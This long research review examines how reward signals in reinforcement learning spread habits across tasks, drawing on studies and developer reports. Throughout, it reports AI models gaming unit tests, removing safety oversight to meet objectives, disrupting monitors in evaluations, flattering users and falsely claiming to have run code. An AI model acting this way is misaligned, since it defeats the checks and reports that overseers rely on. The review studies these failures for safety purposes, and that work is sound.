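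A more promising difference is that both studies that found emergent misalignment first described the exploits to the model, in the prompt or in documents. A description groups the exploits under one bad name, and if the prompt also forbids them, each use is disobedience. One could test this by adding the same kind of description to Yudelson and Ivanov's environments and changing nothing else. The published studies may also overstate how common the effect is. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several earlier, unpublished attempts to produce it with reinforcement learning that had failed.

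### Milder changes and an internal warning sign

A score near zero on tests for malice doesn't rule out smaller changes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in two copies of a model from the company's o3-mini family, trained on the same programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that missed tampering with the programming tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a strict grader and almost never cheated. Both copies scored 0% on the paper's main test, a set of 44 prompts that tend to draw malicious answers from misaligned models.

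Three subtler tests gave mixed results. The cheating copy was more likely to confidently answer questions that required a tool it didn't have, and to remove safety oversight when doing so served its assigned objective. It was not more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. During training, false claims that depended on missing tools became more common in the cheating copy and less common in the other.

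This last comparison is unusually close to a test of spillover because the two copies had the same tasks and the same amount of training, and only the grader differed. The habit that changed, answering confidently when the honest response is "I can't check that," is also one that ordinary users would run into. The result suggests that the quality of a verifier affects honesty well outside the tasks it scores. But there was only one run of each kind, and comparing a weak verifier with a strict one doesn't show how either compares with no verifier.

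Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 written examples of cheating on unit tests. This model scored 0% on the main test as well and got worse on all three of the others. The researchers also found increased activity along a direction in the model's internal activations that they call a toxic persona feature. In earlier experiments, adding this direction to GPT-4o had made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models had improved their behavior. The increase may therefore be an early warning that appears before any malicious answers. They report it only for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, so it isn't known whether reinforcement learning had the same internal effect on o3-mini.

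*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) also used supervised fine-tuning. As Yudelson and Ivanov summarize it, the models imitated written conversations in which an assistant games the way its answer will be graded, and many of the tasks did not involve computers. The models then gamed grading on new and more realistic tasks, and some became misaligned in other ways. These results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because a model that imitates examples of cheating also learns other features of those texts, whereas reinforcement learning selects among responses the model already produces. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also had different effects in Kimi and GPT-OSS, which is a reason not to treat them as interchangeable, although the training tasks differed too.

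### Cheating on code with a judge in the same batch

None of the coding runs described so far is known to have combined a verifier with a judge, but Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did so in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a constitution, a short document that set out its character in five rules. Three rules were to avoid harm, to be honest and never to game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. The original model lacked these preferences, so they made it easy to see how much of the training had survived.

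They then trained the model on exploitable coding tasks from Yudelson and Ivanov's collection. In some runs, about a quarter of each step went to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. They measured cheating on new coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by cheating.

The judged reward did not reduce cheating on code, which the models with the constitution learned with or without the judge. But on gradable writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training. This loosely resembles the last row of the toy model, where opposite pressures in one run produce opposite habits on two kinds of task, but the gap on writing tasks appeared even in runs without the judge.

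Among the judged behaviors, the preference for America often faded, even when the judge kept rewarding it, while the preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived. But the preference for America also faded after further training that didn't reward breaking any rule, so cheating was not the cause. One version of the model lied more on a test of factual honesty after training on the exploitable tasks, but training on bug fixes without deliberate flaws also increased lying. Comparing the model only before and after training on the exploitable tasks would have made cheating look like the cause of both changes.

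Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero in all of these runs. The rate was equally low without the judge, so the judge doesn't explain it. Khursheed and colleagues note that their questions were single exchanges, unlike long coding tasks, and that a larger or more similar judged portion might work better. Anthropic's study also suggests that judged training can help. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, varied safety training with human feedback was among the remedies that worked there.

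A second experiment by Khursheed and colleagues used only judged rewards. The judge rewarded the model for answering harmful requests reworded as math problems and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain form. Within 60 updates, the share of new math-form requests to which the original GPT-OSS-20B gave seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82%. The rate also rose somewhat for requests reworded as code, but hardly at all for plain requests or fictional scenes. A reward can evidently tie a behavior to a prompt's format, with some spillover to similar formats.

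Judged rewards can also cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with language-model graders that gave high scores to inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance, or to insecure code. Training in many of these domains made the model misaligned on unrelated questions, which learning to cheat on unit tests had not done. The effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training. The rewarded behavior seems to have mattered more than whether a program or a model scored it, since telling someone to ignore a symptom is much closer to malice than cheating on a unit test is.

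A habit of exploiting judges can also spread within judged tasks. In a replication of an experiment on hidden objectives, Anthropic trained a model with DPO to exploit known biases of reward models. The model then exploited those biases more often, along with five others that the researchers had held back for testing. The experiment had no tasks with verifiable rewards, so it did not test whether such a model would also look for flaws in unit tests.

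### Telling the model that the exploit is permitted

If a developer can't stop a model from learning to cheat, they can still try to change what it learns from cheating. The best-known method is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model in the training prompt that the exploit is acceptable in this case, then omits that statement when people use the model. The idea is that cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character, so reinforcing it need not reinforce bad character. Of the remedies Anthropic tested, this one prevented emergent misalignment most reliably.

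Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect in their own environment. With a prompt that permitted cheating, Llama-3.3-70B cheated almost all the time during training but scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute's team found no such benefit when they trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it. The model learned to cheat with all six, soonest with the request, and the permissive versions produced the highest rates on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague.

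This conflict may be less serious than it looks. The Institute's team trained once with each prompt, and its models showed little misalignment to prevent, so chance could easily have determined how the prompts ranked. Jose and Stastny ran each condition five times and had a clear effect to remove. Their result deserves more weight, though it may not hold for small models.

Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse. Partway through training, they began telling GPT-OSS that cheating was evil and unacceptable. The model briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, and its reasoning never mentioned the ban. Its scores on the misalignment tests did not change. This suggests that breaking a rule is not enough to turn cheating into a general disposition. The prompt may affect how cheating generalizes only if the model takes the prompt's meaning into account when it cheats.

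Permission also seems to work only when it is given during the training itself. Jose and Stastny tried to instill the same idea beforehand, with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, worse than in every run without the documents. When the documents instead linked reward hacking to a style of ethical reasoning that judges acts by their consequences, the model adopted that style after learning to cheat. The documents seemed able to create an association between two habits but not to break an existing one.

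The permission itself may have little to do with the benefit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with a sentence added to the training prompt and almost never once it was removed. The models may have learned to cheat whenever that sentence appears, much as GPT-OSS learned to answer harmful requests in math form. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the benefit to this kind of conditioning on any fixed training prompt, and evidence that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. A run with a fixed but irrelevant sentence would show how much the permission adds.

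A habit tied to a prompt can return when the prompt does. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that statements resembling the training prompt can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when such triggers are present. Low misalignment scores on tests without the prompt are therefore not enough to show that inoculation prompting worked. Anthropic has already used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and people who use such models for coding often write things that sound like permission to cheat. A request like "just make the tests pass" might be close enough to the training prompt to bring the cheating back.

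## What developers of reasoning models report

Some developers of reasoning models apply the two rewards one after the other, others mix them in a single run, and several now train separate specialists and combine them afterwards. Their technical reports cover models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, while most of the experiments above used models with fewer than 10 billion. But the reports rarely compare runs that differ only in the reward. Successive stages usually change the data and settings as well, and companies choose which results to publish. Most of the numbers are benchmark scores, which are evidence about interference. The reports mostly discuss habits without giving measurements.

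### The last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps. It fine-tuned a base model on thousands of conversational examples of reasoning, trained the result by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a stage that used both verifiable and judged rewards. The second fine-tuning restarted from the base model, so habits from the first round of reinforcement learning could reach the final model only through the examples. About 600,000 of those examples were correct solutions sampled from the model from that round. DeepSeek discarded solutions whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, and this kind of filtering can remove a habit without changing the reward.

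*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the final stage lasted 1,700 steps, with general prompts and preference-based rewards added only in the last 400. DeepSeek had found that longer training against its reward model could lead to reward hacking. In its example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. This suggests that a judged reward can interfere with coding, although training on general prompts might have caused some of the decline even with a better reward model.

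The table shows how scores changed over the four steps.

| Benchmark | First fine-tuning | Verifiable rewards | Second fine-tuning | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points in the final stage and Arena-Hard by 16.7. These gains cover all 1,700 steps, including the 1,300 without general prompts. The earlier stage with verifiable rewards is a rough guide to how those 1,300 steps affected chat scores. It raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8, so most of the final-stage gain probably came from the 400 steps with judged rewards.

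Their effect on code is harder to estimate. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points over the whole stage, but it could have risen further by step 1,300 and then fallen. A score from that step would show whether it did.

Some of the Arena-Hard gain may have come from similarities between the reward and the test. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared using a prompt in Arena-Hard's format. The benchmark used a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, but responses that do well with one judge could easily do well with the other.

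DeepSeek also tried to keep its helpfulness reward model from influencing the reasoning by giving it only the final answer. A separate safety reward model receives the reasoning too. Training can still reinforce the reasoning indirectly, as in Bhaskar and colleagues' chat-trained models.

DeepSeek did run a direct comparison for one habit, mixing languages in the reasoning. To stop it, DeepSeek added a rule-based reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, on both reasoning and general tasks. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually got worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. Math scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Rewarding a desired habit directly can evidently correct a side effect of checking only the final answer, with a small loss of skill.

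### Small losses in Qwen3

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that other developers copied R1's recipe, including Alibaba for its larger Qwen3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo 7B. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on math and code with verifiable rewards, then fine-tuned it to answer with or without hidden reasoning, depending on a marker in the prompt. A final stage of general reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task.

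That last stage used three kinds of reward. Rules scored tasks such as following instructions and formats, a language model scored some responses against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored open-ended responses. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage. Alibaba's own tests include CounterFactQA, which measures whether a model notices that a question has a false premise, and LengthCtrl, which measures whether creative writing has the requested length.

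| Benchmark | Reasoning on: after math and code | Reasoning on: after fine-tuning | Reasoning on: after general stage | Reasoning off: after fine-tuning | Reasoning off: after general stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
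| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 84.9 | 87.3 |

Alibaba's team suggests that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized ability on hard problems. The team chose to accept this loss to make the model more versatile. But most of the loss on the AIME came during fine-tuning, before the reward model was used. The general stage lowered the AIME score by only half a point, or about ten of 1,920 attempts, which could be chance. The clearest loss during that stage was 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench.

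With reasoning turned off, the same stage raised the AIME score by 2.5 points and left LiveCodeBench almost unchanged. General training therefore didn't weaken all math and code performance. It may have changed how the model reasons at length, for example by making it stop sooner. Counting the reasoning tokens before and after the stage would show whether it stops sooner.

CounterFactQA and LengthCtrl come closer to measuring habits. Scores on both improved during the general stage, whereas the studies of abstention found that training on ordinary math problems made models worse at admitting that a question has no answer. The improvement may not come from the reward model, because Alibaba also gave rewards for following length instructions and designed rewards for some tasks to reduce invented facts.

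### One mixed stage or several stages

DeepSeek later combined both kinds of reward in a single stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes training specialist models in areas such as math, programming and writing, then fine-tuning one model on their responses. That model then went through a reinforcement learning stage that mixed reasoning, chat and agent tasks (using tools over many steps). The reward for reasoning and agent tasks combined rule-based scores, a length penalty and the language-consistency reward. For general tasks, a language model scored responses using a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt.

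DeepSeek says it used a single stage because this balances the domains and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training. The model was slightly behind the specialists before this stage, and DeepSeek reports that the stage effectively closed the gap. By contrast, Cai and colleagues' mixed run fell short of both single-domain models. The results may differ because DeepSeek's model had already learned from the specialists' responses before the single stage began.

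The training lasted thousands of steps, far more than the 400 that DeepSeek had allowed for preference rewards in R1. DeepSeek may have been willing to train for longer because it had changed the judge. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, compares two kinds of learned scorer. Reward models that output only a score are efficient and consistent, but a policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. Language models that write an evaluation are harder to exploit but less consistent. Zhipu combines both with rule-based rewards in its general stage.

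Two settings in V3.2 are also relevant to spillover. DeepSeek subtracted the group mean from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rubric scores affected how strongly general tasks influenced the model. It also found that the best strength for the penalty on drifting from the reference model varies by domain, and that math often does best with a weak penalty or none. A stronger penalty on chat prompts could help preserve the model's habits there, even when the judge neither rewards nor penalizes them, while leaving the model free to change on math.

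*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a rare comparison of mixed and single-domain runs by one developer. The Allen Institute for AI trained a base model directly with reinforcement learning, in separate runs on single domains and in a run on a mixture of domains. The mixed run improved in every domain, but did less well in each than the run on that domain alone. If the runs were of similar length, part of this shortfall could be due to less training per domain. The runs were compared on reward during training, so the result gives little evidence about the model's habits.

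In one training stage for GLM-5, Zhipu mixed math, science, code and tool-based reasoning in roughly equal shares, and it reports stable, significant gains in each area. This doesn't contradict the Olmo 3 result, because an area can improve in a mixed run and still improve less than it would alone. All four areas used right-or-wrong scores, so this stage did not test mixing in judged rewards.

NVIDIA has gone furthest in combining tasks in one run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a unified stage that covers math, code, software engineering, office work, safety and chat, among other tasks. NVIDIA calls this training with verifiable rewards, but it isn't clear from that label alone what scores the chat answers. For its earlier Nemotron-Cascade, the company trained chat in a separate stage.

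### Repairing the damage from earlier stages

Zhipu trained GLM-5 in separate stages, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and then on general tasks graded by a mixture of rules and learned scorers. Its developers warn that optimizing for different goals in sequence can cumulatively degrade skills learned earlier. DeepSeek cited the same problem as its reason for merging the stages, but Zhipu addressed it by adding a final stage of distillation.

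In this stage, saved versions of the model from earlier stages act as teachers. Each teacher guides the model on prompts from its own training set, so the version saved after reasoning training can restore math skills, while the version saved after general training helps preserve chat. Zhipu describes this as a quick way to recover skills, but that description alone doesn't show how much each stage had lost.

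R1, Qwen3 and GLM-5 all introduce preference rewards late in training, whereas *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the reverse order. The Allen Institute for AI first tuned its models on preferences from GPT-4o, which rated responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. It applied verifiable rewards last, as it did for Tülu 3, which became less likely to abstain in that final stage.

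Preference data still indirectly influenced the last stage of OLMo 2's training. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions used PPO, which needs a critic to predict rewards, and the developers initialized each critic from a reward model trained on preferences. Only correctness determined the reward, but the critic's early predictions could affect which responses training reinforced. A control run with a critic trained from scratch would show whether this affects the model's habits.

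A developer can also leave out the reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes doing this deliberately, for a model whose training prompts all have answers a program can check, to keep reward-model noise from dominating the gradient. This removes one source of interference, but verifiable rewards can still change how the model behaves in conversation.

### How distillation could limit spillover

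Distillation in GLM-5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash works much as it did in *To Mix or To Merge*, with the student writing the responses. A score for each token takes the place of the usual advantage:

**advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)**

A student that learned to recheck its work in math might begin a sentence with "Wait" while answering the wedding question. If the student gave that word a probability of 0.20 and the chat teacher gives it 0.02, the advantage is log(0.1), or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on rechecking would not have had this effect.

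Distillation could thus remove the most worrying spillover in the toy model, where a habit spreads to chat because the judge neither rewards nor penalizes it. This is an inference from the formula, and it depends on the teacher not having the same habit. If a chat teacher had learned to flatter users because its reward model scored flattery highly, the student would learn to flatter them too.

How a developer trains the teachers also matters. GLM-5's general teacher had already been through reasoning and agent training, so it could have picked up habits from both. Xiaomi trained its specialists separately, so the math reward could not directly change the other teachers. But Xiaomi included responses from specialized models in the fine-tuning data, and habits can spread through imitation, as Fan and colleagues concluded about overlong reasoning.

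Training a student to match its teachers' probabilities may also preserve differences in policy entropy, or how varied a model's word choices are. Li and colleagues found that training on math or code made word choices less varied on every task they tested. A student with separate math and writing teachers could instead learn to be predictable on math and more varied in stories. This is not guaranteed, because the student has one set of parameters, so updates for one teacher can affect its responses to another's prompts.

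### Results from combining specialists

Xiaomi adopted distillation because improving one skill makes others worse, which the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls the "see-saw" effect. Its specialist models covered math, general reasoning, safety, coding, search and tool use. Programs and a language model assessed correctness on tasks with checkable answers. For qualities such as helpfulness and safety, a language model scored responses against detailed rubrics.

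The table shows some of the results. In two rows, the best available teacher was the student's own earlier version.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | Best teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
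| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

Xiaomi's developers write that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains, but their results don't fully support this. The student beat the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, but on web search it recovered less than a third of the teacher's lead.

The 3.9-point fall in the creative writing score is the most relevant result here. Writing was not among the specialists' areas, so training on those areas could have interfered with it. However, the score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts rose by about as much. A single comparison before and after distillation can't distinguish interference from chance or from a change in style that the judge scored lower.

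By default, Xiaomi also adds ordinary reward-based advantages to the distillation score. The two rewards can then influence the same update again, which can bring back the problems of scale and indifferent judges. A run with distillation alone would show how much of the result depends on the added advantages.

DeepSeek has moved in the same direction. It used judged rewards for 400 steps in R1 and a long mixed reinforcement learning stage in V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a process much like V3.2's, except that distillation entirely replaced the mixed stage. V4 therefore combines the different rewards only indirectly, through the specialists' probabilities.

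*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that V4 used more than ten teachers and matched their probabilities over the full vocabulary. The survey places the methods used for KAT-Coder-V2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 in the same broad family. It adds that developers must decide which teacher applies to a prompt, how much weight to give it, and what to do when teachers favor conflicting behavior.

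In *Micius-Flash* (2026), the developers combined four specialists and assigned each response to a single teacher based on the type of task. How prompts are sorted then matters. Under such a rule, a question about splitting the cost of a wedding among seven people could go to either a math teacher or a chat teacher, and the answer might take on quite different habits depending on the teacher.

Distillation may also be popular because it takes less compute. When Alibaba continued training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math and code, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours and the model scored 67.6 on the 2024 AIME. With distillation from a larger model, it scored 74.4 after 1,800 GPU hours. But these figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher. *To Mix or To Merge* counted the compute used to train its specialists and found that a mixed run took less.

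Developers can also distill a model between rounds of training. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that Zhipu trained an earlier model on agent tasks until progress slowed, used its responses as new fine-tuning data, and resumed reinforcement learning from the improved model. In each round, the developer can filter out unwanted habits, as DeepSeek did for R1. Without filtering, the next round would start from a model trained on those habits.

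The next table compares the pipelines whose developers describe both a side effect and how they responded to it.

| Report | Date | Order or mixture | Source of judged reward | Side effect reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | Verifiable first, both in the last 400 steps | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Coding fell as the helpfulness reward rose | Kept the judged part short |
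| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | May 2025 | Verifiable first, then a general stage with both | Reward model trained on human preferences | Small losses on hard math and code | Accepted the losses |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Both in one stage | Language model with a rubric for each prompt | Forgetting in multi-stage training | Merged the stages |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | January 2026 | Separate specialists, then distillation | Language model with rubrics | Gains in one skill cost others | Distilled from several teachers |
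| *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Reasoning, agent tasks, then a general stage with both | Reward models and language models | Cumulative loss of earlier skills | Distilled from earlier stages |

Most of these entries describe a problem and the solution the developer adopted. This is to be expected from companies presenting a finished model, so the table probably understates how often side effects remain. Qwen3 is the clearest exception, because its developers published a loss they had decided not to fix.

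### Habits that developers noticed

GLM-5's developers observed that optimization using only model-generated responses tends to produce writing that is "verbose, formulaic" or lacking in nuance, so they added responses by skilled human writers as examples. This happened in the general stage, which suggests that training on general tasks can encourage elaboration there. It doesn't show that elaboration spread from math or later spread to it.

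Verifiable rewards can also lead to almost no reasoning, in contrast to R1-Zero's long reasoning. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, warns that a model can learn to write just "No" in its reasoning section for every prompt. The checker evaluates only the final answer, so empty reasoning doesn't reduce the reward if the answer is right.

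DeepSeek trained V4's specialists under different settings for its three reasoning modes. Each mode has its own length penalty, maximum length and response format, and the mode with the most reasoning also begins with a special instruction. In terms of the toy model, this should help V4 adjust the length of its reasoning to the mode rather than follow a habit shared by all prompts. But a chat question and a math problem in the same mode may still not get suitable amounts of reasoning.

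DeepSeek also trained an experimental version of V3.2, called V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data alone. Comparing the two models' math solutions could test for spillover in the other direction, from chat to math, because it would come close to comparing a mixed run with a run that has no judged reward. Length would be a poor measure because Speciale had a weaker length penalty, extra data, and a different reward method for proofs. Praise for the user's question would be a better measure. If it appeared in V3.2's math solutions but not in Speciale's, the chat rewards would be a plausible source.

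## Investigations of behavior found in deployed models

When people notice an odd habit in a released model, investigators have to work backwards to its cause. A developer can search its reward records, training data and saved versions of the model, but rarely has a second model that differs only in the suspected reward. The evidence below mostly concerns habits rather than benchmark scores, and none of it includes all the comparison runs needed to measure spillover.

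### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best-documented account of a reward given in one condition changing behavior in others. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in harmless metaphors.

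The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy," used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to make the model act as a playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin," or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses.

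OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning responses that contained creature words with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored those with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI doesn't describe the scorer, but playfulness can't be checked against an answer key, so this was presumably a judged reward.

The reward applied only to prompts with the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion on prompts with and without it.

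Mentions can grow by the same proportion in Nerdy and other responses even if they are far more common in Nerdy ones. If they rose from 1% to 4% of Nerdy responses and from 0.01% to 0.04% of the others (invented numbers), both rates would have quadrupled. In the toy model of elaboration, the probability of a rare habit is close to e^(s + u_d), so raising the shared parameter s multiplies the rate by the same factor on every kind of prompt. Nearly equal growth therefore suggests that training mostly changed the shared parameter. The large gap in rates between Nerdy and other responses could come from the Nerdy prompt, which already called for playful language.

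### Direct transfer and reused responses

The habit could have spread to ordinary conversations directly, through shared parameters. It could also have spread through training data, because one model's highly rewarded responses that mention goblins can be reused to fine-tune a later model.

The parallel growth during reinforcement learning is evidence for direct transfer, since a model can learn from reused responses only after being fine-tuned on them. As evidence for the second route, through reused responses, OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The model also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often, while most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. However, its training began before OpenAI found the cause,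 so the same reward may also have acted on it directly.

OpenAI measured the reward's preference for creature words and the growth in creature mentions with and without the prompt, and inferred that the preference caused the growth. Responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so comparing responses that differ only in that word would show whether the reward favored the goblins themselves. OpenAI also reports no run without the Nerdy reward, so another reward in the same run could have caused the parallel rise in mentions if it favored creatures on every prompt.

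The fixes don't settle the question either. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins fell, but this removed a prompt and did not change the model. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, it will be hard to know which change caused it.

### Recreating the habit in small models

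Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on answers that mention goblins, using a single system prompt in each training run, then tested the models under other prompts. How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant," the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of responses under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. After training under a playful mentor prompt, the rate under that prompt was 62 percentage points above the average under the others.

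The researchers attribute this to a default persona that influences a model's behavior under every prompt. If a training prompt keeps the model close to its default state, training changes the default and the habit spreads. They measured each prompt's distance from the default by comparing the model's average internal activations under that prompt with those under no system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, covering four habits and 15 training prompts, habits stayed more confined to the training prompt when it was further from the default. The correlation between distance and confinement averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

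Most goblin mentions should therefore have stayed within the playful persona, which seems to contradict OpenAI's finding. Both results can hold because OpenAI reports growth relative to a starting rate that may have been tiny. A fourfold rise from 0.01% would be too small to see in an experiment where the habit reaches 60%. Zhao and colleagues also trained the goblin models by imitation, whereas OpenAI's case began with a reward.

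Their two-stage runs are more relevant to the reuse of responses. They first fine-tuned a model on goblins without a system prompt, then trained it on a second habit under a persona prompt. When the second habit was also goblins, the gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. When it was sycophancy, the gap also fell, from 20.7 points to 7.4. So once goblins enter ordinary fine-tuning data, habits that a model later learns under one personality may spread further. This is an inference from small models, as OpenAI has not reported such a test.

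The researchers could also largely limit the habit to the prompt used in training. While training Qwen on goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, they penalized any change in its responses without a system prompt. Goblin mentions fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under the other prompts and rose from 56.0% to 61.0% under the training prompt. A similar penalty nearly eliminated cheating in a coding run with an exploitable grader. Such a penalty would be harder to use in a mixed run, where the developer usually wants ordinary chat responses to change too.

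### Goblins in a coding tool

OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblin metaphors while testing it in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. This suggests that a judged reward for personality can affect how a model talks while it works on code. Unit tests would not prevent this, because a metaphor in the explanation doesn't make a program fail. The situation resembles the toy model's case of an indifferent judge, with a verifier in place of the judge.

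But OpenAI gives no figures for Codex and doesn't say which tasks the Nerdy reward covered. If some were coding tasks, the goblin habit could have appeared in Codex without spreading from chat. Codex may also invite playful language by itself, since OpenAI jokes that the tool is "quite nerdy." The habit is therefore good evidence that a style can spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded, but weak evidence that judged rewards on chat change behavior on tasks with verifiable rewards. It provides no evidence that the code itself got better or worse.

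### Flattery in GPT-4o

In an earlier case at OpenAI, several rewards acted on the same conversations. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

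Simple arithmetic shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while newer rewards score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the newer rewards have a share w of the total weight, the candid reply leads by

**(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w**

The first change raises w to 0.2 and leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.4. A second change of the same size raises w to 0.4 and puts the candid reply behind by 0.2, so training reinforces flattery. These numbers are invented, but they make OpenAI's explanation plausible. The same could happen in a mixed run if a new reward weakened one that had been suppressing an unwanted behavior.

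OpenAI observed the sycophancy but inferred its cause. It reports no run that removed the thumbs-up reward or changed only the weight of the main reward. It says user ratings can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had also seen cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's usual tests also failed to detect the sycophancy. Evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

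OpenAI later reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy in GPT-5. During training, it scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. Like DeepSeek's reward for consistent language, this reward targeted the behavior directly.

### Actions that o3 invented

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. It found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it could not take, such as running code when it had no tool to do so. When users questioned these claims, the model often defended them. This behavior might have come from rewards for correct answers.

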